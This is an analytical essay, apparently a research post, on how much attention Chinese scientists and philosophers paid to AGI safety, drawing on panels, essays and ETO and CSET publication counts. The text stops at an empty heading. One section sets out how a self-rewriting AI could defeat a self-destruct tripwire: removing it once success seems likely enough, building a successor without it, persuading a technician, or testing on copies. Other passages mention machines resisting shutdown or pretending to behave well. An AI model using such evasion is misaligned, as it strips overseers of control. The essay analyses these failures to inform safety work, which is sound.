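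For any consistent formal system F that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, the theorem shows that there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove. Some philosophers infer that a person who sees that G is true is doing something no machine can do. But the person has only established "if F is consistent, then G", which F can also prove. To conclude that G is true, the person would have to know that F is consistent, and people usually don't know this about a complicated system.

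The other two arguments are no better as reasons to ignore AGI safety. The lack of a valid test is itself a safety concern, because engineers could build strong AI without noticing. The comparison with birds shows that a machine can do a job differently, but not that it will do the job less well or be safe, since aircraft do not flap their wings and can still drop bombs.

Bin Liu also accepts nearly every premise needed to argue that AGI is dangerous. He writes that weak AI is developing much faster than expected and may come to perform as if it had cognition and understanding. A machine that only behaves as if it wanted to stay on will resist being switched off just as well as one that really wants to, so his conclusion does not answer the usual Western arguments for danger.

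Lin Huimin, a computer scientist who chaired the panel that Zhao recorded, argued that computers can only do what people instruct them to do and cannot extend their own abilities. He cited a proof that no computer can automatically generate programs from arbitrary requirements.

If computers could not extend their abilities, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could not happen. But the proof is about *arbitrary* requirements. Human programmers cannot satisfy every possible requirement either, and they still improve their software. A self-improving machine would only have to write some programs better than its current ones. AI systems now routinely write programs, which makes Lin's view harder to hold than it was in 2022.

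### AGI as distant

Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, mostly argued that general AI was far off. In a 2018 lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, he said that general AI was "still in its starting phase" and had a long way to go. The lecture was translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018). He said that AI systems could recognise faces and diagnose skin cancer but were very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

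Tan blamed several of the field's past downturns on unrealistic goals. In the 1960s, for instance, researchers had such high hopes that they lost credibility when machines could not prove that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous. Zhou drew a similar lesson from an ambitious Japanese programme of the 1980s. He said that high expectations then turned into doubt and research stagnated. A scientist who remembers such episodes has a professional reason to avoid talking about AGI, whether or not it would be dangerous.

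This explains part of the silence on AGI in China, but little of any difference between China and the West. The early failures Tan describes happened mainly in Western research, so American and British scientists had at least as much reason to be wary.

Tan was inconsistent about AGI. He told the legislators that all-round human-level intelligence was the "grand ultimate goal" of AI. But he said on the 2022 panel that an AI with human intelligence as a whole was "neither possible nor necessary", and that it should not be a major direction for research. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant something stricter by "as a whole".

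Distance alone is not a sufficient reason to wait. Let T be the number of years until AGI and L the number of years that research on controlling it would take. Waiting is safe only if T is greater than L by at least the length of the wait. Someone who puts off the research by w years should therefore look at

P(T < L + w),

the chance that AGI arrives before the work is done, and not at the most likely value of T. Huang's forecasts for AGI have stayed near 2045 since 2015. In 2021 that left 24 years, which is plenty if the control problem takes ten years to solve and too little if it takes thirty. Nobody knew which was closer to the truth.

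Tan could fairly reply that nobody in 2018 knew what an AGI would look like, so early research on controlling it might have been wasted. This is the best argument for waiting, but it applies more to detailed engineering than to general questions, such as how to tell whether a system is only pretending to behave well.

A scientist can also think AGI is distant and still worry about it. Sheehan reports that at a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao Wen described AGI as a distant possibility, three years after he co-wrote a paper that predicted disaster from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion.

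Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, gave priority to problems that already existed. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2022 speech in which he said that people had already lost control of robots while machines were still rudimentary, although they had expected this to happen only when robots' intelligence approached or surpassed their own. He was referring to the difficulty of controlling neural networks, and he recommended rigorous evaluation and supervision at every stage from research to use.

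Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells technology for securing AI systems, so he had a commercial reason to stress present dangers. But his point is a good one, and it counts against leaving AGI safety for later, because people who cannot control simple machines have little reason to expect that more intelligent ones will be easier to control. Zhang saw a conflict between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. He has also warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". However, the measures he proposed in 2022 were for existing systems, so most of his concern falls under AI safety in the broad sense.

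### AGI as better not built

Zhou's advice not to build strong AI is a very cautious position on AGI safety, and it does not depend on anyone solving Bostrom's control problem. But it leaves almost no trace in the kinds of evidence people usually count. A scientist who thinks strong AI should not exist has little reason to write papers on how to control it, so there could be a fair amount of concern even if there are few papers.

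Zhou's advice against making self-conscious machines has two weaknesses. First, it works only if nearly everyone follows it, and some people will want such machines. Fu Xiaolan, a psychologist on the panel, said that an AI would seem to need self-consciousness to live and cooperate with people as a counterpart. Second, the advice covers only deliberate attempts to make a machine self-conscious. A company that wants only useful tools will keep making them more general, since a tool that does more is usually worth more, and it could arrive at something close to AGI without aiming for it.

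Later in the discussion, Lin asked the panel which social and ethical problems AI might cause. Tan mentioned deepfakes, privacy, employment and unequal access, and said that whether AI is a devil or an angel depends on the person using it. Liu Zhuojun, a mathematician, did not want algorithms to decide whether to launch a missile. Others brought up rude chatbots and the loss of creative work. Fu raised harm from stronger machines, saying that some users feared it. Zhou answered that researchers only wanted to make helpful tools and should explain this better to the public.

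In April 2022, prominent Chinese scientists on a panel discussed the dangers of AI at some length, but none proposed research on controlling AGI. This supports the claim that attention was low in absolute terms, but it is only one panel, and the editors had invited its members to compare human and artificial intelligence. A Western panel with the same brief might have had a similar discussion.

### Ng and Tse

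In a February 2022 talk for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, Kwan Yee Ng, then a research analyst at Concordia, an organisation that promotes safe AI development in China, said that Chinese researchers and policymakers had shown increasing interest in AI safety over the previous few years. But she added that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability rather than topics closer to alignment, such as goal specification.

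Ng said that China had safety researchers but that many of them worked on safety in the broad sense, a distinction the 2021 paper had left out. Her employer had some stake in both parts of her message, since growing interest made its work look promising and the remaining gap made it look necessary. She gave no figures and did not compare China with the West, where many safety researchers also worked on robustness.

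She also cited the 2021 paper as an example of growing interest and mentioned that it acknowledged the relative lack of attention to AGI safety in China. Her agreement with Gao and Huang on that point therefore adds little independent evidence. Her remark about what safety researchers worked on is more valuable because she did not take it from Gao and Huang.

Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, came closer to disputing the claim. In a May 2024 podcast from the Carnegie Council, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, he said that Chinese AI safety and governance was "richer and more diverse" than many people abroad realised. His colleagues had expected their report *The State of AI Safety in China* to be about 50 pages long, but it ran to more than 150. According to Tse, Chinese experts followed European AI legislation and OpenAI's alignment work daily, while foreign experts often knew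 very little about work in China.

This is a reasonable warning to anyone who sees little Chinese work in English and concludes that there is none. It applies less to the 2021 paper. Gao and Huang read Chinese and held senior positions in Chinese science, so a lack of information abroad cannot explain why they thought their colleagues neglected AGI safety.

Tse's examples are also mostly about governance. They include binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and local policies on large models. Many date from 2023 or later. Ng said on the same podcast that technical safety research in China had become more advanced in the last year, and that the increase in its volume and quality was among Concordia's biggest updates since October 2023. So there was presumably much less of this research in 2021.

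Concordia had a stake in how foreigners saw China. Tse said the report's main aim was to improve international understanding and cooperation, and in 2023 his organisation had publicly argued for bringing China into the first global AI safety summit. This stake may have influenced which examples he chose, but it is no reason to doubt them.

### Carnegie's retrospective and later disputes

Sheehan's August 2024 essay covers the whole period but names few scientists who voiced concern before ChatGPT. Besides Gao, the main one is Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities. Yao began mentioning safety issues in public talks around 2020. In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to always remain under human control. Even so, Sheehan writes that concerns about extreme risks stayed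 "on the margins" of Chinese technical and policy debate for the time being.

He cites much more evidence from after ChatGPT's release. In the first half of 2023, the dean of BAAI and a former president of Baidu spoke publicly about AI safety, and Yao spoke about it more often and more urgently. That October, Yao and Xue Lan, who chaired the ministry's committee, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper that warned of human extinction and asked large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

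Sheehan thinks such people matter because senior academics have more say in policy in China than in the United States. Their statements are therefore worth studying, but they are better evidence of which views had influence than of how many researchers shared them. The same limit applies to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), which compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries.

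The leaders may also not mean what they say. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on safety to place themselves among the world's farsighted scientists, especially if they started recently and say little of substance. By this standard, Huang's 2015 article is better evidence of real interest than most of what Chinese scientists said after ChatGPT. The paper considers it quite unlikely that the experts speak mainly to impress foreigners, because most of the statements are in Chinese and many come from events with Chinese audiences.

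The same writer notes, however, that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, although Huang has led it and spoken about the risks for years.

Observers still disagree about how much changed after 2022. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst who worried that the United States would move too slowly, told a congressional hearing that he suspected China was having no parallel conversation about the risks. That month the Carnegie Endowment reported that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

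China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) criticises the belief that Chinese and Western views are converging, and names Sheehan and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among those who hold it. Its main example of imagined convergence is a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, this is a serious objection to reading company pledges as concern about AGI, but it is a weaker objection when a scientist speaks explicitly of human extinction.

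MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements, including one from Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the United Nations Security Council that people had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind. MIRI is an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has an obvious interest in showing that China might agree to one. Zeng's statement is clear regardless of who collected it, but he made it in 2023.

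*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (early 2026) is more critical of the quality of the thinking. It examines the views of three of the most vocal scientists on safety, Huang, Zhang and Zhou Bowen (the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory), and finds them broadly reasonable but sometimes "somewhat fuzzy or not fully thought-through". Its writer's impression is that their ideas have not been tested by the kind of argument found in Western online forums. Huang and Zhou Zhihua did argue in 2018 about whether anyone should build strong AI, but not about how to control it.

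## Chinese philosophers on superintelligence

In 2018, the same year Zhou and Huang debated whether anyone should build strong AI, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang published a long essay on what would make it safe for people to live with a superintelligence. Zhao works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and is not the Zhao who recorded the 2022 panel. If "academia" includes philosophers, his essay is some of the best evidence against the claim that Chinese academics paid little attention to AGI safety.

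Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at the University of Oxford, publicised the essay in English in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of his newsletter of translations. According to Ding, Zhao's four near-term worries are self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons.

Zhao finds a paradox in self-driving cars and distinguishes it from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The cases do differ, because the bystander faces a single emergency and a manufacturer must decide in advance what thousands of cars will do. On unemployment, Zhao remarks that Marx failed to predict high technology. He later wrote that new jobs would probably replace the lost ones, and that he was more troubled that people would lose the experience of work. He worries about estrangement for a similar reason. If machines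 met every need, people would no longer need one another, and he thinks they would also lose interest in one another.

### Conditions for living with a superintelligence

Zhao regards superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently collapse humanity's prospects. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019), he argued that the danger comes from an AI's self-consciousness, not its capacity. He thinks people can control any machine that lacks self-consciousness, however powerful, but that a machine able to reflect on its own system would know how to remake it with new rules. In his view, even a kind superintelligence would be a loss, because people would have created their own ruler.

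The 2018 essay gives conditions that people would have to meet to be safe:

- Energy must be so abundant that humans and machines need not compete for it.
- The machine must contain a mechanism that destroys it if it tries to alter its own program.
- The world needs a new political order, which Zhao calls *tianxia*, or "all-under-heaven".

The energy condition seems the weakest. By Bostrom's reasoning, a superintelligence whose goal had no upper limit would always have a use for more energy, and cheap solar power would not make it easier to switch off. Zhao himself has pointed out that people fight over power and status, which lose their value when everyone has them, so abundance would not end human conflict. It isn't obvious why a self-interested machine would be easier to satisfy than people are.

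Zhao has a better argument for the political condition. He observes that choices that are rational for each party can produce a result that is irrational for all of them. A country or company that holds back from a dangerous technology puts itself at a disadvantage, while the others may go ahead anyway. Ethical appeals are too weak to prevent this, so he wants a world constitution and institutions that can enforce it.

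Under *tianxia* the whole world would be one political unit with nobody outside it, and avoiding mutual harm would come before maximising anyone's own interest. Zhao also sets a stricter standard of progress than economists usually do. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Zhao's "Confucian improvement" requires that whenever one person gains, everyone gains:

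if Δu_i > 0 for some person i, then Δu_j > 0 for every person j,

where Δu is the change in a person's well-being. The difficulty is getting there. States that cannot agree to restrain AI are unlikely to agree on a world constitution, which asks far more of them. And if they could agree on one, they could presumably have signed a treaty on AI first.

### Would the self-destruct mechanism work?

Zhao's technical condition resembles what Bostrom calls a tripwire, a device that shuts a system down when it detects signs of dangerous activity. Zhao later specified that an attempt to delete the mechanism should also set it off.

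A system able to rewrite itself might leave the mechanism in place for a while, because a failed attempt to remove it would end the system's chances of achieving anything. Suppose that, measured by its own goal, the system expects V₀ if it leaves the mechanism alone, V₁ if it gets rid of it, and nothing if it destroys itself. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the system does better by trying whenever

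p > V₀ / V₁.

If removing the mechanism would make the system ten times as effective, the system should try to remove it once its chance of success, p, exceeds 10 percent. Greater intelligence raises p and probably V₁. The mechanism would therefore restrain weak systems fairly well but hardly restrain a superintelligence.

The system may not need to touch the mechanism. It could write a new program with the same goal but no bomb, or persuade a technician to remove the bomb. It could also experiment on copies of itself, losing only a copy with each mistake.

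It is also unclear what would count as altering the program. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numerical settings that training adjusts. If adjusting them sets off the mechanism, the system destroys itself as soon as it learns anything. If it doesn't, the system can change itself a great deal without setting it off.

Zhao hoped that Gödel's incompleteness theorem would help. He thought that every system has a gap it cannot close from within, and that engineers might build the mechanism around such a gap. But the theorem is about proof, and a machine can delete a piece of software without proving anything about it.

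Zhao has conceded much of this. He presents the device as philosophical imagination and grants that a self-reflective AI might crack any program that people write. He also fears that a malfunctioning superintelligence might destroy itself after humanity has come to depend on it. By 2021 he had concluded that the only sure protection was to forbid developing all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. This is close to Zhou Zhihua's advice, but Zhao had first considered how a safeguard might work and why it might fail.

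### Zhao and Bostrom

Some of Zhao's thinking is clearly independent of Bostrom's. He published a book on *tianxia* in 2005, nine years before *Superintelligence*, and later applied the idea to AI. His emphasis on self-consciousness has no counterpart in Bostrom's main argument. However, Zhao fears a self-conscious machine mostly because it could examine and rewrite its own rules. A machine could have this capability without any inner experience, so the two philosophers may be closer here than Zhao's wording suggests.

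Bostrom and Zhao disagree most about human values. Bostrom thinks people must find a way to load them into a superintelligence. Zhao wrote in 2019 that an AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility is based on them. He later added that people's values conflict, so an AI that adopted one set would oppose the people who held another. He also expected a superintelligence to delete any ethical code that restricted it, much as a person removes a computer virus.

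If the code only limits how the machine may pursue some other goal, Zhao is right that the machine has a reason to get rid of it. If the values in the code are themselves the machine's goal, it has a reason to protect them, as it would any final goal. Bostrom's hope depends on the values being the machine's goal, while Zhao seems to assume they are only a limit. Zhao's point about conflicting values holds in both cases.

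Zhao would prefer a superintelligence with no desires, emotions or values, which he compares to the Buddhist ideal of a mind free of preferences. But a machine has to rank some outcomes above others to choose any action. One with no preferences would be harmless but useless, so nobody would have a reason to build it.

### Ding's use of the essay

Ding was the China lead for an AI governance programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He first heard of Zhao when a friend passed the essay along, and a professor of political philosophy then told him that Zhao was very influential in China. After summarising the essay, Ding wrote that people should dispel the "fiction" that there were no discussions of AI ethics in China. 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* lists several beliefs about China that he rejected, including the slightly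 weaker one that it had little to no discussion of AI ethics and safety.

Zhao's essay suits Ding's purpose because one serious contribution is enough to refute the belief that no discussion exists. It can't refute the claim Gao, Huang and their colleagues made three years later, that Chinese academics *rarely* attended to AGI safety, because a few philosophers could have written about superintelligence while nearly everyone else ignored it. Ding was also unfamiliar with Zhao, which shows how easily a foreign specialist could miss such work and is a reason to be careful with any claim that little of it existed.

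### Other philosophers

Other Chinese philosophers wrote about very capable AI in these years, but several doubted that it raised a new problem of control. In *How Will "Strong AI" Change the World?* (2016), Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun discussed AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a leading Go player. They argued that existing kinds of machine would not get out of control, except in the way that aircraft, dams or nuclear power might.

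Zhai and Peng do cite Western safety work. They report a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that researchers should consider how to turn human values into code so that machines do not threaten human survival. They reply that this raises no essentially new difficulty, and that the underlying problem is how to stop a few people who control a technology from damaging everyone else's freedom and dignity. That problem is real, but Russell's is different. Unlike a dam, a machine that pursues a goal may resist correction even if everyone in charge of it means well.

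Han Shuifa (2019), in *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, took the danger more seriously. Han, a philosopher at Peking University, accepted that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity. He nevertheless defended a positive outlook, on the ground that people improve their own intellectual abilities as they invent and upgrade AI. This is true but insufficient, because it matters who improves faster. If human ability H grows at a steady rate h and machine ability M at a higher rate m, machines catch up after

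t = ln(H/M) / (m − h)

years, however impressive h may be. Good's intelligence explosion would make m grow as well.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan used Marx's historical materialism to argue that AI's benefits and risks both come from its use, which ultimately depends on how a society organises production. An economic system can affect how recklessly companies develop AI, but a machine with a badly specified goal could be dangerous under any system, and Yuan's argument hardly accounts for that kind of accident.

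The largest collection came from the Berggruen Institute, an American organisation with a research centre at Peking University. *Intelligence and Wisdom* (Song, 2021) contains essays by nine philosophers, including Zhao. The project began in late 2017. According to *Context and Inquiry*, part of the book's introduction, participants were asked about the changing nature of humans and machines, an ethical framework for relations between them, the values AI should have, and the future of Chinese philosophy. The question about values was the closest to alignment, but none of the questions directly concerned how people could keep control of a superintelligence.

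Not all of the nine had Chinese affiliations. Stephen Angle and Robin Wang worked at American universities, and Li Chenyang at one in Singapore. Li's approach to machine ethics is still worth comparing with Bostrom's. He draws on Mencius's view that morality grows out of innate compassion, and suggests giving robots an overriding principle against hurting others. He takes the idea of regulating robots by rules from Xunzi, who thought people acquire morality from society. Li discusses Asimov's laws and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but not technical work on alignment. His proposal is a form of direct specification, so Bostrom's objections to Asimov's laws also apply to it.

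### Less panic

Song, who directs the institute's China centre, thinks existential risk from AI caused much less panic in China than in the West. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she reports that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. She also points out that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above everything else in the universe, and that the *Book of Changes*, an ancient classic, treats constant change as normal.

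Neither tradition gives a good reason for calm. Someone can deny that humans are supreme and still object to their extinction. Accepting change is sensible when people can adapt to what follows, but extinction would leave nobody to adapt. Zhao uses the *Book of Changes* to reach the opposite conclusion. He infers from its principle of *shengsheng*, roughly the continuation and flourishing of life, that people should not develop any technology capable of destroying humanity.

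Song organised the discussions, so her comparison with the West is informed, but it is still an impression, and she gives no figures for either side. She also compares how alarmed philosophers were, and a philosopher can pay close attention to a danger without being alarmed by it. Her account of what did trouble Chinese philosophers is more telling. They worried about gene editing and the loss of autonomy and purpose, and Confucians especially worried about robots taking over family duties such as elder care. Most of these concerns fall outside AGI safety.

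### Philosophers and computer scientists

Chinese philosophers have since drawn more directly on Western safety research. Yang's *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025) assesses scientific proposals such as "superalignment", the attempt to align a superintelligence. Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes going beyond alignment to "value symbiosis", in which humans and machines would benefit and recognise each other.

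There is less evidence that philosophers influenced computer scientists in the early 2020s, though the two groups did meet. Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes a workshop at Peking University where AI scientists gave technical answers to philosophers' questions. According to Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the AI scientist Zeng Yi was one of the 17 contributors to the Chinese edition of the collection, published in March 2020.

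The *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* lists Zhao's 2019 article among its most cited. Many of those citations probably came from other philosophers, since the journal covers the philosophy, history and sociology of science. Zhao left it to engineers to say whether anyone could build his detonator. Gao, Huang and their colleagues took their philosophy from Bostrom when they wrote about controlling a superintelligence in 2021.

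## Publication counts for China and the West

Gao, Huang and their colleagues wrote that Chinese academics rarely attended to AGI safety, but they gave no figures. Eight months after their paper appeared, Toner and Acharya published a study that compares countries by counting papers, though it covers AI safety in the broad sense.

### Clusters of papers that cite each other

Toner and Acharya used a database that their employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had assembled from six collections of scholarly literature, including the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, which covers Chinese journals. CSET's software had sorted the papers into clusters based on citations between them. A cluster on safety can therefore include papers that a keyword search would miss because they use unusual words for the subject.

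To find clusters of safety research, Toner and Acharya chose keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning", along with general ones, including "superintelligence" and "AI alignment". They left out "distributional shift", although it names one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because the phrase is used throughout machine learning. They then looked for clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI, and found 42. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any in which less than 40 percent of the sample seemed relevant to safety.

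The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers, about 0.8 percent of the more than 1.9 million papers in AI research as a whole.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% | Growing fast, but clearly behind the United States |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% | Far behind the United States |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 56–81% | Third, after the United States and the European Union |

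The estimates of relevance are rough. Toner and Acharya give a margin of 10 percentage points either way, and they list the relevance of one reward-learning cluster as 81 percent in one place and 56 percent in another.

The growth in China's output was most striking in robustness, where both Chinese and American output rose rapidly between 2018 and 2020. But more than 70 percent of the robustness papers come from a single cluster of research almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as Liao and colleagues' work on an image-cleaning defence.

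Interpretability is closer to what worried Gao and Huang, who named uninterpretable models as a source of AGI risk, but Chinese researchers published far less on it than American ones. This seems at odds with Ng's remark that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability, though "many" could still be far fewer than in America. The European Union was a close second to the United States. Toner and Acharya suggest that a 2016 European privacy law may have helped, because it might oblige companies to explain automated decisions. If so, Europe's high publication count also has little to do with AGI.

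Reward learning looks closest to Bostrom's problem of giving a machine the right goal, and China rose to third place in this area after several years of growth. However, the largest cluster, with 2,252 papers, is mostly about robots that copy what they watch people do. Toner and Acharya say including this work was a borderline decision. A robot that copies how someone folds a towel has not learned much about what that person values, so third place is weak evidence of Chinese interest in AGI safety.

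### The cluster on AI risks and futures

Toner and Acharya found one more cluster that failed their test because fewer than half of its papers were about AI in the technical sense. It contains 1,268 papers on superintelligence, the singularity, AGI and the risks of AI, and a little technical safety research. The most cited work in it is *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book by Ray Kurzweil. *Concrete Problems* is next, followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose image of rising water Gao and Huang borrowed.

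This cluster is the nearest thing in the study to a literature on AGI safety. Toner and Acharya judged about 41 percent of it relevant; the rest included futurism and surveys of public opinion. That leaves only about 520 papers, or one for every 3,700 papers on AI. Academics outside China therefore rarely wrote about the subject, whatever was true within China. Toner and Acharya plot the cluster's output by region but draw no conclusion about China, noting only that the cluster has grown steadily since 2010.

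### A search in Chinese

Toner and Acharya repeated some of their searches with Chinese translations of their keywords, in case the English ones had missed a body of Chinese work. They found no further clusters, and inferred that Chinese researchers either publish on these topics in English or cite enough English-language work to end up in the same clusters. Another possible explanation is that there was little Chinese work to find.

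The check was informal and could detect only a fairly dense concentration of papers. It would have missed a few dozen Chinese articles on superintelligence scattered among clusters on philosophy or computing. The choice of translation also affects search results, since a search for *tongyong rengong zhineng* would not find titles that use *qiang rengong zhineng*, as the title of Gao and Huang's paper does.

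Even so, the check makes it unlikely that China had a large, separate safety literature that foreigners could not see. The check is useful because CSET later lost access to many Chinese journals, so its newer counts cannot show whether such a literature existed.

### Counting with a classifier

The newer counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, which classifies individual articles instead of clusters. Its staff defined AI safety research and marked 2,806 articles as relevant or not based on their titles and abstracts. ETO then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

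People do not find the judgement easy. ETO's *Documentation* for the database reports that when other researchers independently marked 256 of the articles, they agreed with the original label 75 percent of the time. The classifier has its own errors. Of the articles that it labels as safety research, 73.1 percent deserve the label (its precision), and it finds 79.8 percent of the articles that deserve it (its recall). If it labels N articles, the true number should therefore be about

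N × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 0.92N.

More than a quarter of the articles counted do not belong, but the classifier misses enough others that the total is only about 9 percent too high. Comparing countries also requires the classifier to have similar error rates for Chinese and American articles.

ETO presents the results on a public dashboard called the Research Almanac. ETO's *Documentation* for the dashboard explains that an article counts once for each country where an author has an affiliation, so a paper by authors at Stanford and Tsinghua counts once for the United States and once for China.

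ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers worldwide published about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of AI research. American researchers contributed to 40 percent of these articles and Chinese researchers to 12 percent. Among the most-cited 10 percent of each year's articles, the American share was 58 percent and the Chinese share was 20 percent.

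### Safety's weight in each country's research

These shares need to be compared with AI research in general, since a country with few AI researchers would publish few safety papers however much it cared about safety. But ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covers the same six years, found that China published more AI articles than any other country.

A specialisation ratio makes the comparison:

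specialisation ratio = (country's share of safety articles) / (country's share of AI articles).

A ratio of 1 means safety makes up the same share of a country's AI research as of the world's. For top-cited articles, China's ratio is 20/31, or about 0.65, and the United States' is 58/36, or about 1.6.

| 2017–2022 | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI articles | 18% | 25% | 17% |
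| Share of all safety articles | 40% | 12% | 19% |
| Specialisation ratio | 2.2 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| Share of top-cited AI articles | 36% | 31% | 19% |
| Share of top-cited safety articles | 58% | 20% | 15% |
| Specialisation ratio, top-cited | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

By ETO's count, China published fewer AI safety papers than the United States, and they made up a smaller share of its AI research. Safety's share of AI research was about half the world average in China and more than twice the world average in the United States.

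Chinese researchers seem to have given comparatively little of their effort to AI safety as a whole, not just to AGI safety. Gao and Huang complained only about AGI, but ETO also counts research on robustness, interpretability and many other topics. China's ratio is low even with these included, despite the fast growth that Toner and Acharya saw in robustness.

The gap in highly cited safety research was mainly between China and the United States, rather than between China and the West as a whole. Europe had a larger share of all safety articles than China and a much higher ratio. Among the top-cited safety articles, however, China had 20 percent and all of Europe had 15 percent, and China's ratio was not far behind Europe's. The citation figures may somewhat overstate China's position, because a large research community can raise its own citation counts by citing itself.

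Safety's share of AI papers falls when a country expands other kinds of AI research, so a low share does not by itself show a lack of interest in safety. ETO notes that Chinese researchers concentrated on computer vision and robotics. If a government funds thousands of papers on face recognition, safety's share falls even if the amount of safety research stays the same.

### Later editions

ETO has updated its figures twice, each time dropping the earliest year and adding a new one. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023. The current edition covers 2019 to 2024, for which ETO's dashboard lists 11,829 American and 6,772 Chinese safety articles.

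| Period | Safety articles | US share | Chinese share | US share, top-cited | Chinese share, top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied by the shares) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

ETO must have counted articles differently in the two editions, so the figures don't show that the American share halved while China's stayed the same. Forty percent of 30,000 is about 12,000 American articles for 2017 to 2022. The edition for 2019 to 2024 has slightly fewer, although it replaces two early years with two later ones and reports that American output was growing. If the counting method had stayed the same, the number would have gone up.

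ETO changed its methods between editions. Its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes new software for identifying each author's organisation and country, and warns that some publication counts fell as a result. ETO also stopped using the Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7 percent of its publications. It found that this loss was spread fairly evenly across regions, so the new treatment of affiliations is more likely to have affected regional shares. Shares from different editions cannot be combined into a trend because of these changes.

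Comparisons within one edition are safer. Between 2019 and 2024, the yearly number of safety articles grew by 365 percent in China and 66 percent in the United States. If each country's output grew at a constant rate, the totals imply about 1,500 American and 460 Chinese articles in 2019, 1,850 and 850 in 2021, and 2,500 and 2,100 in 2024. These figures are rough because real growth was less smooth, and ETO noticed an especially big jump in 2023. By these estimates, China was publishing a little under half as many safety articles as the United States around the time Gao and Huang were writing, and had nearly caught up three years later.

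Chinese safety research also grew faster than Chinese AI research as a whole. For the same six years, ETO counts 459,932 Chinese AI articles, with growth of 119 percent, and 261,681 American ones, with growth of 35 percent. Safety's share of Chinese AI research therefore roughly doubled (4.65 / 2.19 ≈ 2.1), while the American share rose by about a quarter. Over the whole period, safety made up 1.5 percent of Chinese AI articles and 4.5 percent of American ones.

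Tsinghua University published 588 safety articles in these years, second to Carnegie Mellon's 646, and had more top-cited safety articles than any other institution. Google published 363 safety articles, and Tencent, which published the most of any Chinese company, had 162.

### Articles published only in Chinese

ETO counts an article only if it has an English title or abstract. Many Chinese journals print English abstracts, including the one in which Gao and Huang published, so an article written in Chinese can still be counted if the database covers its journal. ETO says that Chinese policies have made publication data from China hard to obtain, and that earlier versions of its database covered Chinese journals better.

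These missing articles lower the Chinese totals, but they may not explain the whole deficit. Their effect on the specialisation ratio is less obvious, because ETO is missing Chinese-language articles on every part of AI, and adding them would increase the denominator too. The ratio is too low only if the missing articles deal with safety more often than the ones ETO includes.

If ETO missed as many Chinese AI articles from 2019 to 2024 as it counted, about 7.6 percent of the missing articles would have to be about safety for China's overall rate to match the American rate of 4.5 percent. That is five times the rate among the counted articles. Toner and Acharya's Chinese keyword search makes this hard to believe, because they still had access to the Chinese journals and found no such concentration.

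The missing articles matter more for AGI safety in the narrow sense, where a few dozen papers could change the comparison. Chinese philosophers and senior scientists often write about superintelligence in Chinese magazines and journals, and a database of mostly English research is likely to miss these articles.

### What ETO's definition covers

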